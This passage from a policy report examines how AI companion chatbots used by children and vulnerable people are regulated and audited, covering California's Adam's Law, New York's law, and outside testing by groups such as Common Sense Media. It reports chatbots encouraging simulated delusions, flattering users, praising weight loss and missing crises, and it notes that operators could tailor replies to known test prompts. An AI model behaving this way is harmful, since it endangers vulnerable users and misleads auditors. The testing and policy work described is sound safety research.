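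Litigation may also affect how carefully companies test. Harshita Ganesh, whose commentary Austin discusses, expects companies with a record of thorough, repeated safety tests to do better in court. That is a strong reason to carry out audits. But a company that finds a danger and doesn't fix it has created strong evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing. Courts could make companies less likely to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

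Confidential settlements keep much of what a case uncovers from the public. Other parents can't learn from Character.AI's settlements with Garcia and the other families what went wrong or whether the company promised to change anything. A family that has lost a child may have good reasons to accept such terms. A judge could require safety records to be published, or the parties could agree to publish them, but neither happens automatically.

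Finally, plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after it agreed to settle with Garcia, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* lists families' lawsuits among the company's troubles. OpenAI and Google can afford large awards, but a small companion app with a few hundred thousand lonely users may have no insurance and little money, so its owners can close it and leave an injured user with nobody to collect from.

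## The case for independent audits required by law

Device regulation depends largely on what a maker says its product is for, while courts and attorneys general mostly act after someone has complained or been hurt. A legislature can avoid both problems by requiring audits. The law can define the products it covers by what they do, set a date for the audit, and make operators open their records to an outside auditor even if no user has complained.

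The biggest advantage of audits required by law is probably the right to see records. In the invented case of Maya, the 15-year-old with the history essay, an auditor with legal authority could require the operator to provide its crisis protocol, the results of its tests on long chats, and an account of what it did when a test went badly.

A legal duty also changes the incentive to test. Today, an operator that tests thoroughly pays for something its competitors can skip, and risks creating evidence against itself. If every operator has to test and keep the results, careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage.

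California has gone furthest in turning this argument into law, but its statute does less than supporters first proposed.

### How California arrived at Adam's Law

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 was California's first law on companion chatbots, and early versions required third-party audits. The trade group TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that legislators removed the requirement after companies explained that it would be burdensome and could expose proprietary information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill without the audit requirement in October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025).

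SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to refer users in crisis to a hotline. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. People injured by a violation can sue.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a ban on children using these products. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

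Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure that included risk assessments and audits. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups attacked the measure's content and the idea of OpenAI writing its own regulations, and Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". The partners put the measure on hold, but legislators used its framework as the starting point for two matching bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. The main defendant in the families' lawsuits therefore influenced the law that will require OpenAI to be audited.

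LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that Padilla had AB 2023 set aside on 30 August 2026. The Senate gave SB 1119 final approval the next day by 39 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law's official short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

In June the bill still required annual audits, with every full report going to the attorney general. Under the April version, according to a fiscal analysis, the attorney general would also have written rules on auditors' eligibility, ethics and procedures and set up a process for researchers to get access to audit data. The final statute drops all of this, along with punitive damages and an annual public report by the attorney general, which some summaries of the law still mention.

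### The risk assessment

From 1 July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must complete a risk assessment before offering Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. Operators must consider four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

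Under SB 1119, the operator must summarise its test results for each harm and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and research it consulted, and name or describe any outside experts who helped develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify relying on them alone. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found and document them.

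One assessment can cover a group of comparable chatbots. A chatbot already on the market doesn't seem to need an assessment until its operator changes it substantially, but few operators go long without changing their chatbots.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks the operator's internal controls, processes and systems against the law's requirements. For vulnerable children, the most important requirement is a crisis protocol that refers a child to a hotline or similar service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

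For children, operators must also turn off memory and push notifications by default and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 things, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or conscious, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

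Maya wrote her despairing message in the third hour. Under these rules, the assistant would have stopped before then if the operator knew her age and no parent had lifted the limits. But suppose she had written it in the first hour and the assistant had still offered to finish her essay. An auditor would examine the protocol and the tests behind it, and might discover that nobody had tested indirect remarks like hers.

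The auditor might also miss the problem. The report must describe the operator's policies, the measures it took against each risk and the tests it ran to see whether they worked. But the law doesn't require the auditor to send the chatbot any messages or to find out what happened to any child. In the terms used earlier, this is an audit of procedures that covers behaviour mainly through the operator's own tests and hardly covers outcomes.

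The auditor has a right to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. The operator can require the auditor to read it on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The law also requires operators to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This requirement replaced the 48-hour deletion rule in the June text. The duty begins only once the operator has warned a parent about an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It never starts if the assistant misses Maya's crisis and nobody tells the operator what she did next.

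### When audits begin

Operators with chatbots already on the market must complete a first audit by 1 January 2029. After that date, new chatbots must be audited before launch, which will bring California close to premarket review for companion chatbots. Operators must repeat the audit every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that underestimates that risk can therefore delay the audit.

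*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a guide for companies, lists the main starting dates. The following timetable for operators combines those dates with the deadlines in the statute and related laws.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect. Operators must determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, once those protections begin. |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default limits and restrictions on advertising to children begin. Annual reports under SB 243 begin too. |
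| 1 January 2028 | Operators must have tested their safety settings with children and parents. The attorney general must have opened a public complaints system. |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits are due for existing chatbots. Only auditors on a new state register may carry out audits from this date. |
| Two years after the first audit | The next audit is due. |
| 1 January 2032 | The exemption from audits for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue ends. |

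The timetable has two gaps. SB 1119 repeals the existing rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break, but the replacements don't start until July 2027. Children could have fewer protections for six months unless operators keep the old reminders voluntarily. The second gap is that a separate law, AB 1405, doesn't require auditors to register until 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An operator could therefore finish its first audit in 2028 with an unregistered auditor.

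The dates also weaken the claim that audits catch problems before someone dies. The first audits are due more than three and a half years after Adam Raine died, and operators will probably have stopped selling today's models by then.

### Who sees the report, and what happens to offenders

The operator receives the full report and must keep an unredacted copy. Within 30 business days it sends the attorney general a summary, which a responsible officer confirms is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days it must post a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and privacy. The attorney general must keep that report confidential but can use it to enforce the law. Researchers get no special access, so they can read only the summary on the website.

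Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The statute doesn't specify how to count the children affected by a missing audit. If a court counted every child who used the chatbot, a negligent operator with 100,000 child users could owe $500 million. The penalty might be close to nothing if the court counted only children harmed by the lack of an audit.

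Children who suffer actual harm can sue, as can their parents on their behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that none of the other California technology bills it reviewed from the session gave individuals a right to sue. But this right covers only violations of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited behaviour. A family can't sue under this law just because an operator skipped its audit or risk assessment.

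### Other states

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California appears to be the only one that requires independent audits of companion chatbots. Connecticut, Virginia and California (under its separate SB 813) have frameworks for independent verification of AI systems in general.

The main alternative to Adam's Law is New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It prohibits 12 "unsafe" features in chatbots that minors use. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. It may not promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or use health information that a child gave it more than 12 hours earlier. The state attorney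 general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the courts can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, adds that a company could have to shut down its chatbot.

New York requires neither an audit nor a regular report. Its attorney general will run a website for complaints and will have to find violations through those complaints or by investigating.

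| Law | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Crisis protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | No audit; annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Risk assessment, crisis protocol, default limits, measures against 14 behaviours | Independent audit every two years |
| New York, S. 9051-B (2026) | Ban on 12 features for minors | No audit; complaints and state lawsuits |
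| Utah (2025), therapy chatbots only | Disclosure, limits on advertising and data sales | Audit optional, as part of a legal defence, and possibly internal |

New York's law is easier for outsiders to check because it bans particular kinds of reply. An investigator with an ordinary account can ask a chatbot whether it is human and save the answer. In California, one bad reply doesn't prove a violation, because the operator only has to take reasonable measures, and the evidence of those is in its files. But even in New York, an investigator who gets a good reply learns little about the chatbot's many other conversations and has no routine access to the operator's tests.

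Annual reports are a weaker check than either. SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A high number could mean that many users are in crisis or that the chatbot detects crises well, and it doesn't show how many crises the chatbot missed.

### Congress and China

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors nationwide. It would require age verification and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The bill as introduced didn't require audits. It had not become law by late October 2026, when, according to Levy, Congress was doing little to regulate AI and President Donald Trump was warning the states not to. A federal ban that replaced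 state laws could end California's audit requirement before the first audit was due.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a provider to assess the safety of its own service at launch, and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment would cover how the provider recognises users in danger and responds to them. Provincial officials would receive the report, whereas California's attorney general gets only a summary unless there is cause to ask for more. But the draft didn't require an independent auditor.

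### Cost

A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that audits under European law were expensive and trapped companies in a continuous loop of auditing. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that audits would burden small firms the most. Legislators accepted much of this, replacing annual audits with a two-year cycle, which the privacy group Oakland Privacy had also recommended, and exempting operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

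Cost is a poor objection for the companies that remain. Even if an audit cost $2 million, an operator at the threshold would spend 0.2% of its revenue over the two years on audits.

The exemption creates a different problem, because it very likely covers most specialised companion apps. Character.AI's platform sold for about $32 million at auction, so its revenue was almost certainly far below the $500 million threshold. The fiscal analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, and few of them can have revenue near that level. Defenders of the exemption can reply that far more people use the big general-purpose assistants, and that small operators must still assess risks and follow the other rules. Starting with the large operators is reasonable, but until 2032 no outsider has to check whether the small ones comply.

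TechNet made the more basic argument that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. It also complained that legislators were adding to SB 243 before anyone knew whether that law worked. Nobody can refute the first point yet, because California's audits haven't begun. But TechNet's alternative depends on the internal testing being good, and without an outside check the public can only trust the operator's claim that it is.

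### Vague criteria

Several of California's audit criteria are hard to apply. The Chamber's coalition complained that nobody could interpret severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" when children differ so much in development and resilience. It also objected that the ban on attempting to diagnose or treat a child doesn't separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant replies. If a 14-year-old describes a panic attack and the chatbot suggests slow breathing, auditors might disagree about whether that counts as treatment.

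Legislators responded to complaints about the word "sycophantic", which the June version defined by its effect on the user's autonomy. The final text refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". That is easier to understand, but auditors will still disagree about how much praise is disproportionate when, for example, a lonely child shares a poem. New York's bans are no clearer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it's unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version's bans would cover educational and general-purpose tools.

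The usual remedy for a vague statute is detailed regulation. Under the earlier versions, California's attorney general would have written procedures for the audits, but the Chamber's coalition wanted legislators to define the role of audits themselves. The final law dropped the attorney general's procedures and didn't replace them with detailed ones. The state agency that registers auditors can adopt some rules, and professional bodies may develop standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed AB 1405 and SB 813 because national and international standards were still developing. Until detailed procedures exist, auditors may test operators' compliance with the same legal duty in quite different ways.

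### Free speech

Rules about what a chatbot may say to a child could also fail in court. The American Innovators Network warned that a ban on excessive sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff disagreed, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no speech rights of its own, and a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI makes more of the choices itself. But Sunstein also accepts that limits on an AI's speech can violate people's rights, and the staff acknowledged that courts are only beginning to consider the question.

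The audit duty is less open to legal challenge than the list of prohibited behaviours, because an operator can undergo an audit without changing what its chatbot says. The statute also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. If a court struck down the list, an auditor could still check the crisis protocol and the time limits, but not whether the operator tries to prevent flattery.

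### Confidential reports

Companies wanted less disclosure, and the Chamber's coalition argued that publishing internal risk analyses would discourage frank assessments and invite lawsuits. The argument has some merit, since an engineer who expects a memo to become public may leave out the worst result. The legislature accepted it in the case of the audit reports, which it made confidential to protect companies' proprietary information.

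Parents get a high-level summary that the operator posts on its own website. The summary has no required format and no score, so parents can't easily compare chatbots. The attorneys general who signed the letter on sycophancy had wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their findings.

The attorney general is in a slightly better position, but needs a cause to demand the full report, and the operator's own summary may be the most likely place to find one. Complaints from the public will help starting in 2028. Parents would learn much more from a published list of failed requirements, which would reveal few trade secrets if it left out the technical details.

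### Friendship and vulnerable adults

Some child advocates considered the bill too weak for another reason. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the group Parent Collective would support it only if legislators added elements of New York's bill, and a teachers' union asked for a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. An audit can't replace such a ban, because a chatbot that poses as a child's best friend could pass an audit if the law allowed that behavior. Legislators added simulated romance and claims of a special understanding of the child to the list, but they didn't ban simulated friendship outright.

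For vulnerable people, the most serious gap in the audit requirement is that it leaves out adults. Oakland Privacy asked legislators to protect all users, but they declined. SB 243's crisis protocol applies to adults, but no auditor has to check it for them. An operator that excludes children avoids the audit, even if its adult users include people with psychosis who talk to a companion all night. The law would not have required an audit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, or Thongbue Wongbandue, 76.

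Some adults will benefit indirectly. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, and a better crisis detector built for teenagers may well work for adults too. Legislators had reasons to begin with children, since a one-hour limit or a ban on romantic talk would intrude much more on an adult's choices. Those reasons don't apply to an audit of the crisis protocol, which restricts nobody's conversation. California could extend the audit requirement to cover adults without extending the other restrictions.

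## The case for voluntary audits and outside testing

California's first compulsory audits are due in 2029 and won't cover adults. A psychiatrist or a charity can open an account and start testing a chatbot today, in any country, without having to show that it is a medical device or that its maker broke a promise.

Outside specialists can also revise their criteria as quickly as the products change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media published an assessment seven weeks later. By then the FTC had been studying chatbots and children for more than a year.

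Chatbot operators may show an invited auditor material that they would never willingly give a prosecutor. American pilots, for example, report their own mistakes to NASA's confidential programme because they would be less frank with the regulator that can suspend their licences. A chatbot operator might likewise show a trusted auditor the conversations in which its crisis detector failed. The comparison is imperfect because a family that later sued could demand the auditor's report through discovery.

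Voluntary audits and uninvited testing are different, though people often confuse them. In a voluntary audit, the operator invites the auditor, usually pays, and largely decides what the auditor may see and publish. In uninvited testing, a charity, researcher or journalist talks to the chatbot through an ordinary account and publishes the results. Only an invited auditor can expect the frankness of the NASA programme, but unlike an uninvited tester, that auditor cannot count on being free to publish.

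### Audits that operators invited

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its internal tests through the other's developer API, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic had an AI play the user to look for sycophancy and other faults. It found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at first questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions but began encouraging them after a few more messages.

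Both companies published their results that August. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had just released, was much less sycophantic, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's findings contributed to that. The exercise tested models rather than finished products, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT's crisis messages would have appeared. Competitors who test each other also have reason to look hard for faults but to soften their criticism when they report them.

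Studies of outcomes are rarer, but one examined Alongside, a chatbot that American schools provide to pupils. Distress had fallen slightly after one month but had not fallen significantly across the full sample after three, and the results for depression, anxiety and loneliness were largely null. The study compared pupils' scores with their own earlier ones, so even the improvement at one month could reflect an easier month at school. The company deserves some credit for supporting research that produced such unflattering results.

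### How Common Sense Media tests chatbots

The best-known uninvited tester is Common Sense Media, which has assessed AI products since 2024 and works with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to do this work, with an annual budget of $20 million, KRDO reported. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute, though Common Sense Media (2026) says they have no control over the results.

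According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its testers ask the company for information and carry on if it refuses. They pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, and where possible they use teen accounts with the protections turned on. They often repeat a prompt because replies vary. Before publishing, they show their findings to the company, which can correct facts but can't edit the report.

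The testers rate each product on eight principles, such as safety and honest use of data. They also test for five "Red Line" harms: helping with suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality. Products must currently detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis.

A single severe harm can determine a product's overall rating on the Institute's scale. It makes the product high-risk even if the harm is unlikely, and "unacceptable" if the harm is infrequent rather than unlikely. This is sensible when a failure can kill someone. But a mediocre chatbot and a terrible one can easily get the same rating, so parents who want to know which is safer have to read the full reports.

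### The 2025 reports

In spring 2025 Common Sense Media and the Stanford laboratory assessed companion apps, including Character.AI, and concluded that they weren't safe for anyone under 18, as Futurism reported. Character.AI had declined to fill in the disclosure form, which its spokesperson said asked for "a large amount of proprietary information", according to Egypt Independent. The assessment went ahead anyway, and Kentucky's attorney general later used it in his lawsuit against the company.

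Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers used teenagers' accounts for all except Claude, which is for adults only. They based their scenarios on the Stanford psychiatrists' clinical experience of conditions ranging from anxiety to psychosis. For each conversation, they asked whether the chatbot had considered that the user might be in danger and had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm.

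All four chatbots had become much better at answering explicit statements about suicide, but they did worse when symptoms emerged gradually. One tester described signs of psychosis to Gemini and then mentioned inventing a tool that predicted the future. Gemini congratulated her on her "personal crystal ball". Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered hints and more likely to stay on the subject. Common Sense Media still rated the chatbots unacceptable for teenagers' mental health use and advised teenagers not to use them for emotional support.

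Two companies told Education Week (2025) that the report ignored their protections. Meta said the tests came before important updates. The other company pointed to crisis hotlines, break reminders and notifications to parents. Its objection about the notifications was fair, because the testers had expressly excluded them. But alerting a parent doesn't excuse a bad reply, and it helps only if the system detects the danger.

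### Five therapy apps

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), five researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 in more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps between January and April 2026. Stanford psychiatrists reviewed every transcript.

Wysa's consumer app got the worst rating, "unacceptable". It missed a combination of physical signs that clinicians would recognise as bulimia, and it praised the user's weight loss. It also prompted a tester to write a safety plan (a list of steps to take in a crisis) but couldn't find it when the tester needed it later that day. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, replied that the free app was a self-help tool for adults and that the version for schools had different safety controls, according to Hoodline's *Seattle Parents Sound Alarm as Teen Therapy Bots Go Off the Rails* (2026). This is a weak defence, because Wysa's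 terms let 13-year-olds use the chatbot.

The school services Alongside and Sonar did far better, mainly because people were involved. On Sonar, pupils text with trained human coaches, and the AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. When testers simulated a crisis on either service, someone called the fictional child's guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside labelled one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a busy school counsellor could easily have overlooked it.

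The sample is small for so many conditions. If the 3,100 exchanges were spread evenly over five apps and 13 conditions, there would be fewer than 50 per combination, and a single conversation can include a dozen. That is enough to find serious failures but not to estimate how often they happen. The Institute also acknowledges that it didn't study long-term outcomes or whether teenagers follow a chatbot's advice to get help.

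### ChatGPT for Teens

The October 2026 assessment has a better design. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some protections failed and some got worse. It missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals testers thought necessary, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines. The Institute rated it unacceptable and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

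The most worrying finding was that no parental alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI disputed this, telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that linking accounts can take several hours and that much of the alert testing happened before linking was complete. Both explanations fit the results, since an account with weeks of history has also had weeks to finish linking. The testers could find out which is right by linking a new account, waiting two days and then starting the conversation. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the controls because a child seems suicidal tonight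 would want to know about the delay.

OpenAI also said its own data showed that more under-18s were seeing hotline information. Like the referral counts that SB 243 requires, that figure doesn't show how many crises the chatbot missed.

The two sides also disagreed about age checks. Testers registered as adults told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged this but never moved them to the teenagers' version. OpenAI said it deliberately waits for several signals and may need up to two weeks, during which users get weaker protections. So part of the dispute is about how cautious the product should be, which more tests can't resolve.

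### A simpler test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a more mechanical method in August 2025. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one who asked ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about substance abuse. They wrote 20 prompts for each in advance (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*).

For its report, *Fake friend*, the group then sent prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. Almost half of the harmful replies suggested a follow-up, and some of these encouraged the user to continue with the dangerous topic.

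Repeating the prompts gave the group a failure rate that others could try to reproduce. But the developer interface isn't the app a 13-year-old uses, and it may lack some of the app's protections. Academic researchers have since tested the app itself. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, for example, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had people replay risky conversations on a child's account while they watched the parent's inbox for alerts.

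### Certificates for health apps

Certification is a more formal kind of voluntary audit. In Britain, the Organisation for the Review of Care and Health Apps scores apps on data privacy, clinical assurance and usability, and health services use its reviews to decide which apps to recommend. In the United States, URAC, which accredits health care organisations, introduced an accreditation for health care AI in 2025. Companies that develop AI and organisations that use it can both apply.

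These schemes mostly audit procedures. A reviewer can confirm that a company has a privacy policy, a clinical lead and a process for handling complaints. That is useful, especially for small companies that no regulator examines, and it works well for an app with fixed lessons. A chatbot that composes new replies could pass the same review and still fail Maya, the 15-year-old in the invented example, at her 140th message. A certifier would have to run long conversations, and repeat them when the model changed, to catch that kind of failure.

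### What SB 813 offers

California now has a framework for voluntary audits of AI. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which covers the registration of auditors (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

SB 813 creates a category called the independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor recognised by the state's Government Operations Agency for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application rules and criteria. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending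 an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

Under the law, an IVO can assess an AI system's risks or check an operator's internal controls, but no operator has to hire one. An IVO can't issue a state certificate that a chatbot is safe. The state recognises the auditor, and the statute specifies that this recognition doesn't endorse any AI system.

An operator that hires an auditor gains some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Maya's parents could still argue that the auditor never tried a three-hour conversation. The benefit is small because the operator could probably have shown a jury a good audit without the bill.

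An early version of the bill offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its product at the time of the injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, at least for chatbots that vulnerable people use, since nobody yet knows which tests deserve that much trust. But without it, a company that doesn't much fear lawsuits has little reason to pay for an audit.

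The law covers AI in general, and its criteria may not suit mental health. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to include a clinician.

### Easy auditors and misleading seals

When audits are voluntary, an operator can choose a lenient auditor or decline an audit it expects to fail. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on results removes the most obvious incentive for leniency, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to go easy on the operator. Supporters can reply that uninvited testers examine the companies that decline, as they did with Character.AI in 2025. This is a reasonable answer for chatbot replies that anyone can see, but those testers have no access to the internal records of a company that declines an audit.

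A seal may also reassure people about something the auditor never checked. Wysa has published dozens of peer-reviewed papers, and the FDA has given it a Breakthrough Device designation for adults with chronic pain and depression. The designation speeds up the agency's review of a promising device but doesn't authorise it. Much of the research concerns particular groups of adults. A parent who saw "FDA" and "peer-reviewed" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that somebody had shown the app to be safe for a 14-year-old.

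Age ratings in app stores are even less reliable. Apple and Google base them on questionnaires that developers fill in themselves. Youper, a therapy app for adults, carried a 9+ rating in Apple's store.

A certifier could fix some of this by printing on the seal which version it tested, for which users, and how long the test conversations were. A seal marked "tested with adults, single messages only" would mislead fewer parents, though companies would be less eager to display it.

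### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Outside testing could violate an operator's terms of service. A researcher who poses as a 13-year-old gives a false birthdate, and one who simulates hundreds of conversations with suicidal users may look like someone trying to break the safeguards. The operator could close the accounts, which would end the test, or sue.

X, the social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published research on hate speech on the site. X accused it of breaking the site's terms by collecting data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The ruling is encouraging for testers, but the group still had to pay for a defence, and a university's lawyers may prefer to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

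Outside testers have only partial protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer crime charges over good-faith security research. But a test of how a chatbot comforts a suicidal teenager may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support. SB 813 contains no such protection. In December 2025 attorneys general sent a letter asking companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it wasn't binding.

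Operators have some legitimate reasons to restrict outside testing. A person looking for ways around the safeguards could claim to be a researcher, and secret tests can waste real people's time. In the most serious simulation on Alongside, someone began the procedure for reporting a child in danger to the authorities. Registering testers could address both problems, but operators would have to be prevented from recognising the registered accounts, because they could otherwise give those accounts better replies.

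### Whether operators fix what testers find

The clearest example of a fix came after Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots in August 2025. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. But a company can dispute a tester's transcript much more easily than its own leaked rules.

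The evidence is thinner for tests of chatbots' replies. In November 2025 Common Sense Media found that chatbots had improved on explicit suicide prompts, but this followed the Raines' lawsuit and the FTC's orders as well as years of outside criticism. Meta mentioned updates without crediting the testers. Youper disappeared from the app stores in late April 2026, shortly after the Institute sent its preliminary findings to all five companies. Nobody has explained why, and its users got no notice or referral to other care. In October 2026 OpenAI defended letting pupils leave its study mode easily as a deliberate choice and disputed much of the other criticism.

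No public register records which findings operators have fixed. The Youth AI Safety Institute does note any changes a company makes before publication, though, and it plans to automate more of its tests with help from the research groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence, according to its *AI products need a key benchmark*. Cheaper tests would make it easier to check later whether operators had fixed the problems. A tester could publish half of the prompts a chatbot failed, keep the other half secret, and run both sets again six months later. If the chatbot improved only on the published half, the operator would have fixed those examples but not the underlying problem.

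## What evidence can an auditor get?

OpenAI stores tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. A charity that tests ChatGPT through an ordinary account can read only the few thousand it started itself. Auditors who want more have to rely on the operator's statistics, on users who share their chats, on leaks, or on a legal right to see records.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send messages and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, to study its inner workings or retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the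 company's own tests.

For chatbots used by vulnerable people, outside-the-box access is probably more useful than white-box access. An auditor with white-box access could search automatically for suicidal messages that the model fails to recognise. But the company's records could show whether its staff already knew of such failures and what they did about them.

### Ordinary accounts

Anyone can open an account and see roughly what a user would see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. Black-box access works whatever model the chatbot uses, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access.

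Casper and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for an auditor to send a chatbot test messages and read its replies. People can write to a chatbot in far more ways than anyone could test, so the results depend heavily on which messages the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test can also change the replies to those messages without fixing the underlying fault.

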